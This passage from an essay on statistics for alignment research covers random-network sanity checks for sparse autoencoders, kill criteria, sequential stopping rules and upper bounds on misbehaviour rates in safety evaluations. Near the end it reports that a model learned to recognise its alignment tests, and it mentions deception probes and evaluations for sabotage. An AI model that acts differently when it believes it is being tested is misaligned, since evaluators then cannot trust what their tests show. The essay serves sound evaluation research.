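Physicists searching for gravitational waves have used both checks on the same event. In September 2010, the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy picked up what looked like two dense objects spiralling into each other. To estimate how often noise would produce an equally strong event, the analysts shifted the recordings from different detectors against each other by more time than a wave needs to travel between them, so any remaining coincidence had to be chance. Their estimate was about once in 7,000 years. They had drafted a paper by March 2011,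 when they learned that a few colleagues had secretly planted the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. The secrecy mattered because analysts who know where a planted signal is can adjust their search until it finds it.

In an alignment evaluation, the two checks together can also correct a biased count. Suppose the judge flags 10% of transcripts that the team knows to be harmless, and 90% of those in which the team has planted misconduct. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the share of transcripts flagged will be:

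0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

The judge flagged 40 scenarios (20%), which gives a corrected estimate of *p* = 12.5%, or 25 scenarios. The correction works only if the planted misconduct is about as hard to spot as real misconduct. Planted lies that are too obvious make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have undergone more of this testing than most interpretability tools. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model read passages that activate each feature and write a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". A language model then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is called the auto-interpretability score, and researchers have often treated a high score as evidence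 that an SAE has found concepts used by the model being studied.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies:

- One copy replaced every weight with a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the original weights in that part of the network.
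- Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.
- A third used the model's weights as they stood before any training.
- As an emptier null, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never had the same representation twice.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised copies overlapped, and only the pure-noise version fell close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. The trained network's advantage was larger in the smallest models.

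One likely reason is that language is already sparse, since any word or topic appears in only a few texts. Suppose an input **x** combines a few directions from a large set, so that **x** = *D***z**, where most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**, which combines just as few directions. The SAE can still recover these directions, even though the network has computed nothing of interest.

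Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to be simple, responding to one token or a handful at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe, so it can earn a top score without reflecting anything the model has learned.

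### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction. The SAE rebuilds the language model's activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activity. In one baseline, the researchers froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values instead. In a third, they trained the decoder from random directions but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by at most about 37 degrees.

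They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Besides auto-interpretability and explained variance (how well the SAE rebuilds the activations), they used sparse probing, which tests whether the single most relevant feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. They also used causal editing, which tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the scores for one SAE design on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

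| | Fully trained | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen | Decoder nearly frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

On auto-interpretability, a baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from such figures that the baselines match trained SAEs. But their headline comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, which was the frozen decoder for sparse probing and the nearly frozen one for causal editing. No single random SAE did that well on every measure. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs of each type.

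The sparse probing result is the most damaging, because the decoder really was random and the gap was only 0.03. The SAE had 73,728 features, so some will track almost any concept by chance, just as some of the salmon's voxels appeared active by chance. The test then picks the feature that looks most relevant.

The causal editing result is weaker evidence because the nearly frozen decoder could still learn a lot. Each of its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. When the researchers limited the turn to 18 degrees, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but when they allowed no turn, it fell to about 0.56. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on small learned adjustments.

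The editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On a different model, Llama-3-8B, one type of frozen SAE failed in all three training runs, with zero explained variance and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

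Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some directions were active far more often than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one of them explained 67% of the variance despite recovering only three of the 3,200 directions.

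A design that passes a positive control on artificial data may not keep its advantage on real data. On Gemma's activations, the gap between random and fully trained versions was as small for TopK as for the other designs.

### Treating explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that so many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks mainly because the data researchers collect from a network usually fit more than one explanation. Researchers make this worse by rarely measuring how uncertain their explanations are. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the explanation would have fitted a random network equally well.

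To run this test, researchers apply their method to the real network and record how well the explanation fits, using for example a probe's accuracy. They then apply the same method to *B* randomised networks. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

Méloux and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older language model, by training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, with large effect sizes. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 20 randomised copies of BERT. Most of the information they used was evidently in the words of the reviews. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those trained on the randomised copies in the middle layers.

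With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails the test at the 0.05 threshold if even one random network does as well as the real one. A Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The film-review probes also did better relative to the random networks in later layers, so there may be a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

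Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing such a test "a very low bar". The main problem remains that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, each able to produce some behaviour on its own. Two researchers who each find a different pathway will have different explanations that both work. Both explanations may easily beat a random network, so no null experiment of this kind will reveal the conflict.

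To deal with this, they ask researchers to specify three things: a distribution *μ* of questions that the explanation should answer, such as what happens if someone switches off a given component; a class of allowed explanations; and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest average error:

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(true answer to *q*, answer given by *e*)], with *q* drawn from *μ*

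If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers can't determine from the data which is right and should report all of them. The scheme makes vague claims easier to criticise, but it doesn't specify which questions a safety team should include in *μ*, and Méloux and colleagues present it as tentative.

### Bad tools or bad metrics?

The random-baseline results may reflect flaws in the metrics more than flaws in SAEs, since a metric that can't detect a real difference will give similar scores to both sides. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs on trained models may well find meaningful features, and their own measure of how widely features respond did separate trained networks from random ones. They also mention earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more structure in trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say that their findings are not a verdict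 against SAEs. Their results on artificial data are harder to blame on the metrics, though, because they compared the SAEs' directions with the true ones and three of the four designs failed.

A defence of SAEs needs a metric that passes the null. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) offers two for models that process images. The researchers started with photographs that people had labelled with attributes, such as a bird's spotted breast. For each attribute, the matching score measures how well a small group of features reproduces the labels. The researchers then used an image generator to change one thing in each photograph, such as adding spots to a bird's plain breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. The perturbation score measures whether the matching features switch on when the attribute is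 added and off when it is removed. Because the researchers know what they changed, this score has a built-in positive control.

The matching score was clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did worse. One hardly changed, another failed to separate trained from random on the bird photographs, and the third rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

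The matching score rose with the number of features even in untrained SAEs, because a larger pool contains more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score. The corrected score can still be misleading. On the bird photographs, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better while their perturbation scores fell sharply, which suggests that many of the extra matches were only correlations.

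This work counters the claim that no metric can tell a trained SAE from a random one, but an entirely untrained SAE is an easier null than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. The method also needs labelled examples, which a safety team won't have if it hopes an SAE will reveal a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. Where labels do exist, a linear probe may be the better tool, and in these experiments supervised probes had much higher matching scores than every SAE. Better metrics also wouldn't change the weak results on practical tasks that led Google DeepMind to scale back its SAE work.

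### Choosing a null

The pure-noise null in the study by Heap and colleagues was too easy to beat. A team that had run only that null would have concluded that auto-interpretability scores were sound. A null can also be too hard to beat if it retains part of the signal. The nearly frozen decoder has this problem. When a trained SAE fails to beat it, the reason may be that the SAE with the nearly frozen decoder also learned something.

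A good null removes only the factor that is claimed to explain the result, so the choice of null depends on the exact claim. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations as it read their names. For their null, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. The real model's final layers comfortably outperformed this null, which supports the claim that the layers add geographical information. But the embeddings were also trained and already held some of that information, so testing the claim that training taught the model geography would require a null that randomises the embeddings too. Testing this broader claim against the first null would underestimate how much the model had learned.

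The deception probe may be detecting vocabulary rather than deception, so a useful null is a simple classifier that sees only which words each text contains. If this classifier also reaches 85%, using the activations has not improved accuracy. The team could then write honest and deceptive texts with the same vocabulary and test the probe and the classifier on them. The classifier should fall to 50%, but the probe should stay above that if it detects more than vocabulary.

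A positive control can show whether an instrument can beat the null at all. If it can't separate a model deliberately trained to deceive from the null, its failure to separate an ordinary model means little. The gap between the null and the best achievable score also shows how much room a metric has to register improvement. On Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.04 higher than the broken one on causal editing, so even a large improvement in the SAE might barely change the score.

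The choice of null is another researcher degree of freedom. A team that tries several nulls after seeing its results will probably find one that its instrument outperforms, and a critic can usually find one that it doesn't. If the plan names the null and the rival explanation it represents, neither can choose a null after seeing the results.

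## How should the threshold for stopping be set?

Once a team has chosen its null experiment, it still needs to set the numerical result at which it will give up. Statistical significance is easy to write into a plan, but it makes a bad kill criterion because it depends on the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect. If the team with 200 scenarios promised to abandon its training method unless the fall in misbehaviour was significant at the 5% level, its decision would depend partly on how many scenarios it had used.

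Suppose the training really lowers the rate of misbehaviour by 5 points, from 20% to 15%. With a paired standard error of 2.8 points, the measured drop must exceed 5.5 points to be significant. It will fall short 58% of the time, and the criterion would then end the project. With only 50 scenarios, this would happen 86% of the time. A team that wanted to abandon its project could therefore meet the criterion by running a small experiment.

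A very large experiment has the opposite problem, because an effect too small to be useful can still be statistically significant. With 20,000 scenarios, a fall of 0.6 points would be significant, and the project would continue. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had this problem with more than 11,000 paired trials.

An experiment can rule out effects above a certain size, but it cannot show that an effect is exactly zero. A kill criterion should therefore start from the smallest effect worth having. Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

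### What 200 scenarios can detect

Before running anything, a team can calculate how large an effect its design could find. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that would give a significant result with a stated probability, usually 80%. A significant estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that line 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

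minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

For the team with 200 scenarios, this comes to about 7.9 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of claimed improvements in answering questions about videos, describes effects below this size as "more often missed than found". That is slightly too pessimistic, since the team would detect a true 6-point fall 56% of the time. But it would miss a true fall of less than 5.5 points more often than not.

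Rearranging the formula gives the number of scenarios needed to detect an effect of size *δ*:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*²

Here *v* is the variance of the before-and-after difference in a single scenario, about 0.16 in the running example. Detecting a 3-point fall would take about 1,400 scenarios. Halving the effect quadruples the number of scenarios needed, because *δ* is squared.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits *v* into parts that a team can act on separately:

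*v* = *ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B

The first term, *ω*², measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from question to question. The other two terms are each model's prediction noise divided by the number of times it answers each question. In the main example, which has no prediction noise, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure uses *ω*² = 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. In a second example, with prediction noise and 198 questions, the corrected minimum detectable effect is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten.

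The minimum detectable effect also depends on which two models the team compares, because the paired standard error grows with the number of verdicts that differ between them. The team's 7.9 points corresponds to 32 changed verdicts out of 200. If the training changed only ten verdicts, the figure would be 4.4 points. A team can roughly estimate the number of changed verdicts in advance by counting how many change between two runs of the unchanged model.

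An unpaired formula overestimates the sample size that a paired design needs. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. Testing many behaviours at once increases the required sample size, because each test then has to meet a stricter threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, applied a threshold of about 0.001 to each test. Even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs, it could reliably detect only effects of 4 to 5 points.

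### Where the smallest effect comes from

The smallest effect worth having depends on what the team needs, so it can't be derived from statistics. It differs from the minimum detectable effect, which is a property of the experiment. Medicine has a similar idea, the "minimal clinically important difference". *Making 'null effects' informative* cites lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. The accepted minimum is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients begin to call themselves "slightly better" instead of "equal".

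An alignment team can find the smallest effect worth having by asking what it would do differently if the effect were real. Suppose adding one line to the model's prompt would reduce misbehaviour by 5 points with almost no effort. Training that achieves a smaller reduction isn't worth months of work, so the smallest effect worth having is 5 points. For a deception probe, the team might use the smallest gain in accuracy, over a simple classifier that sees only which words a text contains, that would justify reading the model's activations.

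*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also chose 5 points, treating differences between two leading models up to that size as negligible. It justified this by noting that tiers of models were 30 to 48 points apart, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. It repeated the analysis at 3 and 7 points to show how much the conclusion depended on the threshold. Readers may disagree with this kind of argument, but they can see the reasoning behind the number.

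Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a threshold use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is reasonable for reporting a finished study, but it would undermine a kill criterion. The team with 200 scenarios would have to set its threshold at about 8 points, and could then abandon a method that removes 6 points merely because it had written too few scenarios. If an experiment is too small to detect the effect a team cares about, the team should enlarge it or admit that it can't answer the question.

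The threshold also has to be set before the results are known, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold to fit them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering the internal activations of models that use software tools, tested whether two versions of its method were equivalent to within 7 points. All five comparisons fell within that margin, but a reviewer had suggested it after the main results were known, so the study labels the analysis exploratory.

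*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one that its data support. Zhang and Yang (2026) do much the same in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which tests whether newer versions of an AI judge score more harshly. They call the resulting figure an exclusion bound, because it shows which effects the data rule out but not that the remaining ones are negligible. One of their replications, with 33 items, excluded only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and they classify it as inconclusive although the estimate was close to zero. An exclusion bound is a good way to report a null result, but a team still has to compare it with a margin fixed in advance before deciding to stop.

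### A rule with three outcomes

With a smallest effect of 5 points, the team could write the following rule into its plan:

1. Stop the project if the 90% confidence interval for the fall in misbehaviour lies wholly below 5 points.
2. Continue if the interval lies wholly above zero and the estimate is at least 5 points.
3. Otherwise, run a fixed number of further scenarios, once, and apply the first two conditions to all the data.

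The 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The first condition is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, which pharmacologists developed to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were 5 points, rather than zero as in an ordinary test. The interval leaves 5% on each side, and only the upper end matters for stopping, so if the true effect is 5 points, the team will stop wrongly 5% of the time, however many scenarios it runs.

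What changes with the number of scenarios is the rule's ability to end a worthless project. With 200 scenarios, the estimate has to be below about 0.35 points for the whole interval to lie under 5. If the training does nothing, that happens only about 55% of the time. These are the outcomes for three designs, assuming that the estimate follows a normal distribution and that each scenario contributes the same variance throughout:

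| Design | True effect | Stop | Continue | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios | none | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| 200 scenarios | 5 points | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 800 scenarios | none | 97% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 800 scenarios | 5 points | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 200, then 600 more if undecided | none | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 200, then 600 more if undecided | 5 points | 8% | 66% | 26% |

When the training does nothing, the two-stage design stops the project almost as reliably as a test with 800 scenarios, but uses only about 450 on average. However, false stops rise from 5% to 8%, because training with a real effect can now fail at either stage.

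The undecided cases in the last row are a weakness of the rule as written. A true effect of exactly 5 points is on the borderline, so its estimate will often stay near there. The plan needs a default for projects that are still undecided after the second stage. If the default is to stop, the rule ends 34% of projects with a true 5-point effect, up from 8%. If the default is to continue, only about 6% of worthless projects get through. Continuing is clearly the better default for this team. Larger effects don't raise this problem, since a true 10-point fall would pass at the first stage 96% of the time.

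The word "once" in the third condition also matters. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps collecting data until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that doctors rarely adopted it because a trial that uses it may never end if the true effect lies between the two. A project in that position would continue without a decision, which a kill criterion is supposed to prevent.

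Some evaluation software already has a cap on sampling and an explicit undecided result. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether chatbots keep obeying instructions that the user has withdrawn. For each instruction, the software sampled answers with and without the instruction until it could classify the instruction's influence with 80% confidence or had completed 30 rounds. If it reached the limit without enough confidence, it marked the case as undecided, and later steps did not treat the provisional classification as a finding.

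A conclusion about the training recipe requires an interval that also includes variation between training runs, and the rule will then need more data to trigger a stop.

### Looking before the end

The two-stage rule is a mild case of a general problem. Each extra look at accumulating data gives noise another chance to cross the line. A 1978 paper on medical statistics, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulates the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level when two treatments are really the same:

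| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at accumulating data give a lower chance because each look includes the data from the previous ones, but the chance still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

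In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulate a trial of a treatment that does nothing. After 143 patients in each arm, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the difference was still 16 patients, but that was now only 4.5 percentage points (p = 0.212). In a similar case, Zhang and Yang tested whether revising a research proposal with one AI judge's feedback raised its score from other AI judges more than generic revision did. The difference looked significant after nine proposals but had vanished by the planned 20.

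*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* reports that many researchers believe adding participants after a disappointing result is a legitimate way to increase an experiment's power. It can be, if they adjust the threshold for the number of times they test the data.

Group-sequential methods make that adjustment by fixing the number of looks and requiring stronger evidence at each. Ciolino and colleagues describe three sets of boundaries for five evenly spaced looks. Pocock's requires p < 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires p < 0.001 at the first four looks and the usual 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 by the end. It suits a team that wants to guard against early flukes with little increase in the maximum sample size. In simulated tests of two versions of a product, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for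 large-scale A/B testing* found that one interim look with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519.

With alpha spending, a team doesn't need to fix the exact times of its looks. It treats its 5% false-positive rate as a budget and chooses in advance a formula for how much of it to have spent after collecting any given fraction of the data. If a look planned for the halfway point happens at 53%, the formula gives a slightly different threshold.

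The same correction works for false stops. In the two-stage rule, if a 94% interval replaces the 90% interval at both stages, the risk of stopping when the true effect is 5 points falls from 8% back to about 5%.

Anytime-valid tests go further and allow a look after every observation. They can be understood as a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and goes through the scenarios whose verdict changed after training. On each one, it bets 40% of its current money, at even odds, that the change is an improvement. If the training does nothing, each change is as likely to be for the worse as for the better, so the team can't expect to profit, and the chance that its money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units therefore counts as significant at the 5% level, whenever it happens.

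If ten verdicts improve and none get worse, the money grows to 1.4¹⁰, or about 29 units, and the team can stop. If 25 improve and 15 get worse, the team ends with about 2 units, which is very little evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which uses this method to test whether models understand financial charts, notes that it stays valid even if the reason for stopping is "the budget ran out", a common reason in AI research. Being able to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive: ten improvements out of ten give p = 0.001 in a conventional one-sided test, while 29 units corresponds to about 0.035. Each bet also has to be fair given everything that came before it, so ten variants of one scenario can't count as ten separate bets.

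*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluations more efficient, reports that sequential methods can save a lot of computation, though less when the models are hard to tell apart. It adds that these methods need a valid sequential rule. Checking an ordinary p-value after every batch does not meet that requirement.

### Giving up halfway

A team may also want to stop because success has become unlikely. Trial statisticians call this stopping for futility. They usually measure it by conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

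CP = Φ( (*z*√*t* + *θ*(1 − *t*) − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*) )

Here *t* is the fraction of the data collected, *z* is the current estimate divided by its standard error, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is what the existing data will contribute to the final *z*-score. The second is what the remaining data is expected to add, which depends on *θ*, the *z*-score a complete experiment would produce on average. *θ* is unknown, so the team has to assume a value.

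Suppose misbehaviour has fallen by 2 points after 100 of the 200 scenarios, with a standard error of 4 points, so *z* is 0.5. If the team assumes the effect for which the design has 80% power, 7.9 points, then *θ* is 2.8 and the chance of final success is about 39%. If it assumes that the current trend will continue, *θ* is 0.71 and the chance is about 4%. A typical futility rule stops the project when this chance is below 10% or 20%, so the team would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second. The plan therefore needs to specify the assumed effect as well as the threshold.

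The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows how much a stopping decision can depend on the assumed effect. In March 2011, about halfway through, its monitoring board recommended that it stop enrolling patients because conditional power on the current trend was 10%, below the trial's limit of 20%. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the planned effect would have been 62%. When the investigators analysed the data the following year, the drug had significantly delayed the progression of the disease (p = 0.0435). The results also differed because the interim analysis used local doctors' judgements of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review.

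The current trend is a poor guide because early estimates vary widely. Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of missing the effect it was planned to find, and a rule stops it if conditional power falls below 20%. With six looks, calculating conditional power from the current trend raises the chance of missing the effect to 31%. Calculating it from the planned effect raises that chance to at most 12.5%, even if the analysts look continuously. However, when a treatment has no effect, using the current trend can show this after only 20–30% of the trial, sooner than using the planned effect would, according to *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* (2023).

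Reverse conditional power requires no assumption about the effect. It is the probability that an experiment that ends up only just significant would have looked this bad or worse at the same stage. For the team with a 2-point fall halfway through, this probability is roughly 10%, well above the 2.5% limit that Ortega-Villa and colleagues suggest, so the team should continue.

Published trials rarely give enough detail for readers to check such decisions. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the trials it examined claimed futility without giving any statistical details. Eleven reported a value for conditional power, and only two of those stated which assumption they had used.

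Low conditional power can also result from the experiment's design. If the team assumes a 5-point effect, its chance of success was only 42% before the experiment began and is about 15% halfway through. Ortega-Villa and colleagues therefore ask whether a null result is likely and whether it would still be informative. Here, a null result is likely but would mean little. The team may be right to stop this experiment and save the money, but it would have no grounds for abandoning the training method.

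Both groups of trial statisticians advise treating futility rules as guidelines that a monitoring board may overrule. One reason is that the rules don't account for everything that matters, such as what the trial could still reveal about side effects. But the board's members didn't design the trial and have no stake in its success. Most alignment teams have no such board. If they treat their own threshold as a guideline, the people with the most to lose from stopping will decide whether to overrule it.

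### Does the evidence depend on the stopping rule?

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that looking at the data requires a penalty. Suppose two researchers each find 25 improved verdicts and 15 worse ones. One had planned to stop after 40 changed verdicts, while the other kept checking and stopped when the result seemed good enough. If *q* is the probability that a change is an improvement, the probability of either researcher's sequence of verdicts is:

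*q*²⁵(1 − *q*)¹⁵

The decision to stop depended only on verdicts that both researchers recorded, so it provides no further evidence about *q*. Anyone who starts with the same beliefs about *q* should reach the same conclusion from both experiments. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) applies this to the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It argues that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if researchers report Bayes factors. It argues just as firmly that researchers who report conventional error rates must take the stopping rule into account, and compares failing to do so with making up data.

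The argument about the likelihood is sound, but people draw different conclusions from it. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, separate three claims. The first, as above, is that the calculation does not depend on the stopping rule. The second is that the odds are calibrated, so that when the analysis gives odds of 3 to 1 for an effect, the effect should be real three times out of four. The third is that the chance of being misled stays limited when there is no effect, as it does with the bets. They prove versions of all three, but conclude that performance in practice depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis.

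The calibration claim holds if real effects are about as common and as large as the prior assumes. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) objects that most people who use Bayes factors don't have such a prior and instead use a default one chosen for convenience. It argues that only someone whose prior represents their actual beliefs can ignore optional stopping altogether.

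The choice of prior can change the verdict on the same data. With 25 improvements and 15 deteriorations, the odds are 1.5 to 1 against an effect under a prior that makes every value of *q* equally likely, but more than 2 to 1 in favour under a prior that puts *q* between 0.5 and 0.75, a modest improvement. A team that chose between these priors after seeing the data could decide whether its project continues, even if it didn't peek too often. A Bayesian team has to fix the prior and the smallest effect worth having in advance, though it has less reason to fix the number of looks.

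The UK AI Security Institute has built Bayesian stopping into its evaluation tools. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that keeps sampling a model's answers until the 97% credible interval for its score is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, stopping this way would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

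Stopping when an estimate is precise enough is less troubling than stopping when it looks good, because precision doesn't favour either answer. As a fallback, the software also ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wider than the user asked for. This is a sensible way to save money, but in a plan with a kill criterion, a run that ended this way should count as undecided unless the interval excludes the smallest effect worth having.

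### When a null result is good news

In the cases discussed so far, a null result was a disappointment, and the danger was giving up too soon. In a safety evaluation, the developer may instead hope for a null result, such as no sign that the model can help build a weapon or will sabotage its user's work. The danger then is that the developer accepts it too easily.

Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials. If its true rate of misbehaviour were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5%. A model that misbehaved at that rate would do so about 15,000 times in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean trials.

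Zhu reported such bounds in the study of withdrawn instructions, where the stronger models never relapsed into obeying them. Each zero appears with its number of trials and its rule-of-three limit, so readers can see how high the true relapse rate could plausibly be.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this into a formal test. The evaluator sets a maximum acceptable rate, and the model counts as dangerous until the data show that its rate is lower. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. They also offer a version of Wald's sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

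A demanding test can fail a safe model. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 trials with no events. A model whose true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of that limit, would produce at least one event in 300 trials about 26% of the time. If the plan instead allows one event in 473 trials, the risk of passing an unsafe model is the same, and the 0.1% model passes 92% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these rules beforehand. Otherwise a developer whose model fails once in 300 trials will be tempted to run 173 more and apply the second rule.

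The bound also assumes independent trials and a perfect judge. If the 200 scenarios are ten variants each of 20 basic situations, and the variants of a situation always turn out alike, the evaluator effectively has only 20 trials and the bound is 14%. If the judge catches only 90% of misconduct, the bound should rise from 1.5% to 1.7%.

For a related reason, Pilditch's software makes a run harder to stop when the model's score is low. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. A single success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, and a run that ended early might have missed that success.

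Running more trials cannot correct for tests that differ from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had learned to recognise its alignment tests. If it had passed 200 scenarios without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 1.5%, but that bound would have applied only when the model believed it was being tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about capabilities: success on a task proves that a model can do at least that much, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to ask.

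Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps, could add abilities after the evaluation. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify releasing a model, therefore recommends a large margin of safety for arguments that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A developer could provide that margin by testing the model on easier tasks that any dangerous model would have to manage first. A model that fails those is further from being dangerous than one that narrowly fails the real task, and running more trials of the real task would not reveal the difference.

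## Has preregistration made other sciences more reliable?

A threshold in a written plan is useful only if researchers keep to it and their results become more reliable when they do. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and parapsychology have used public plans long enough to compare studies with and without them.

### From trial registries to Registered Reports

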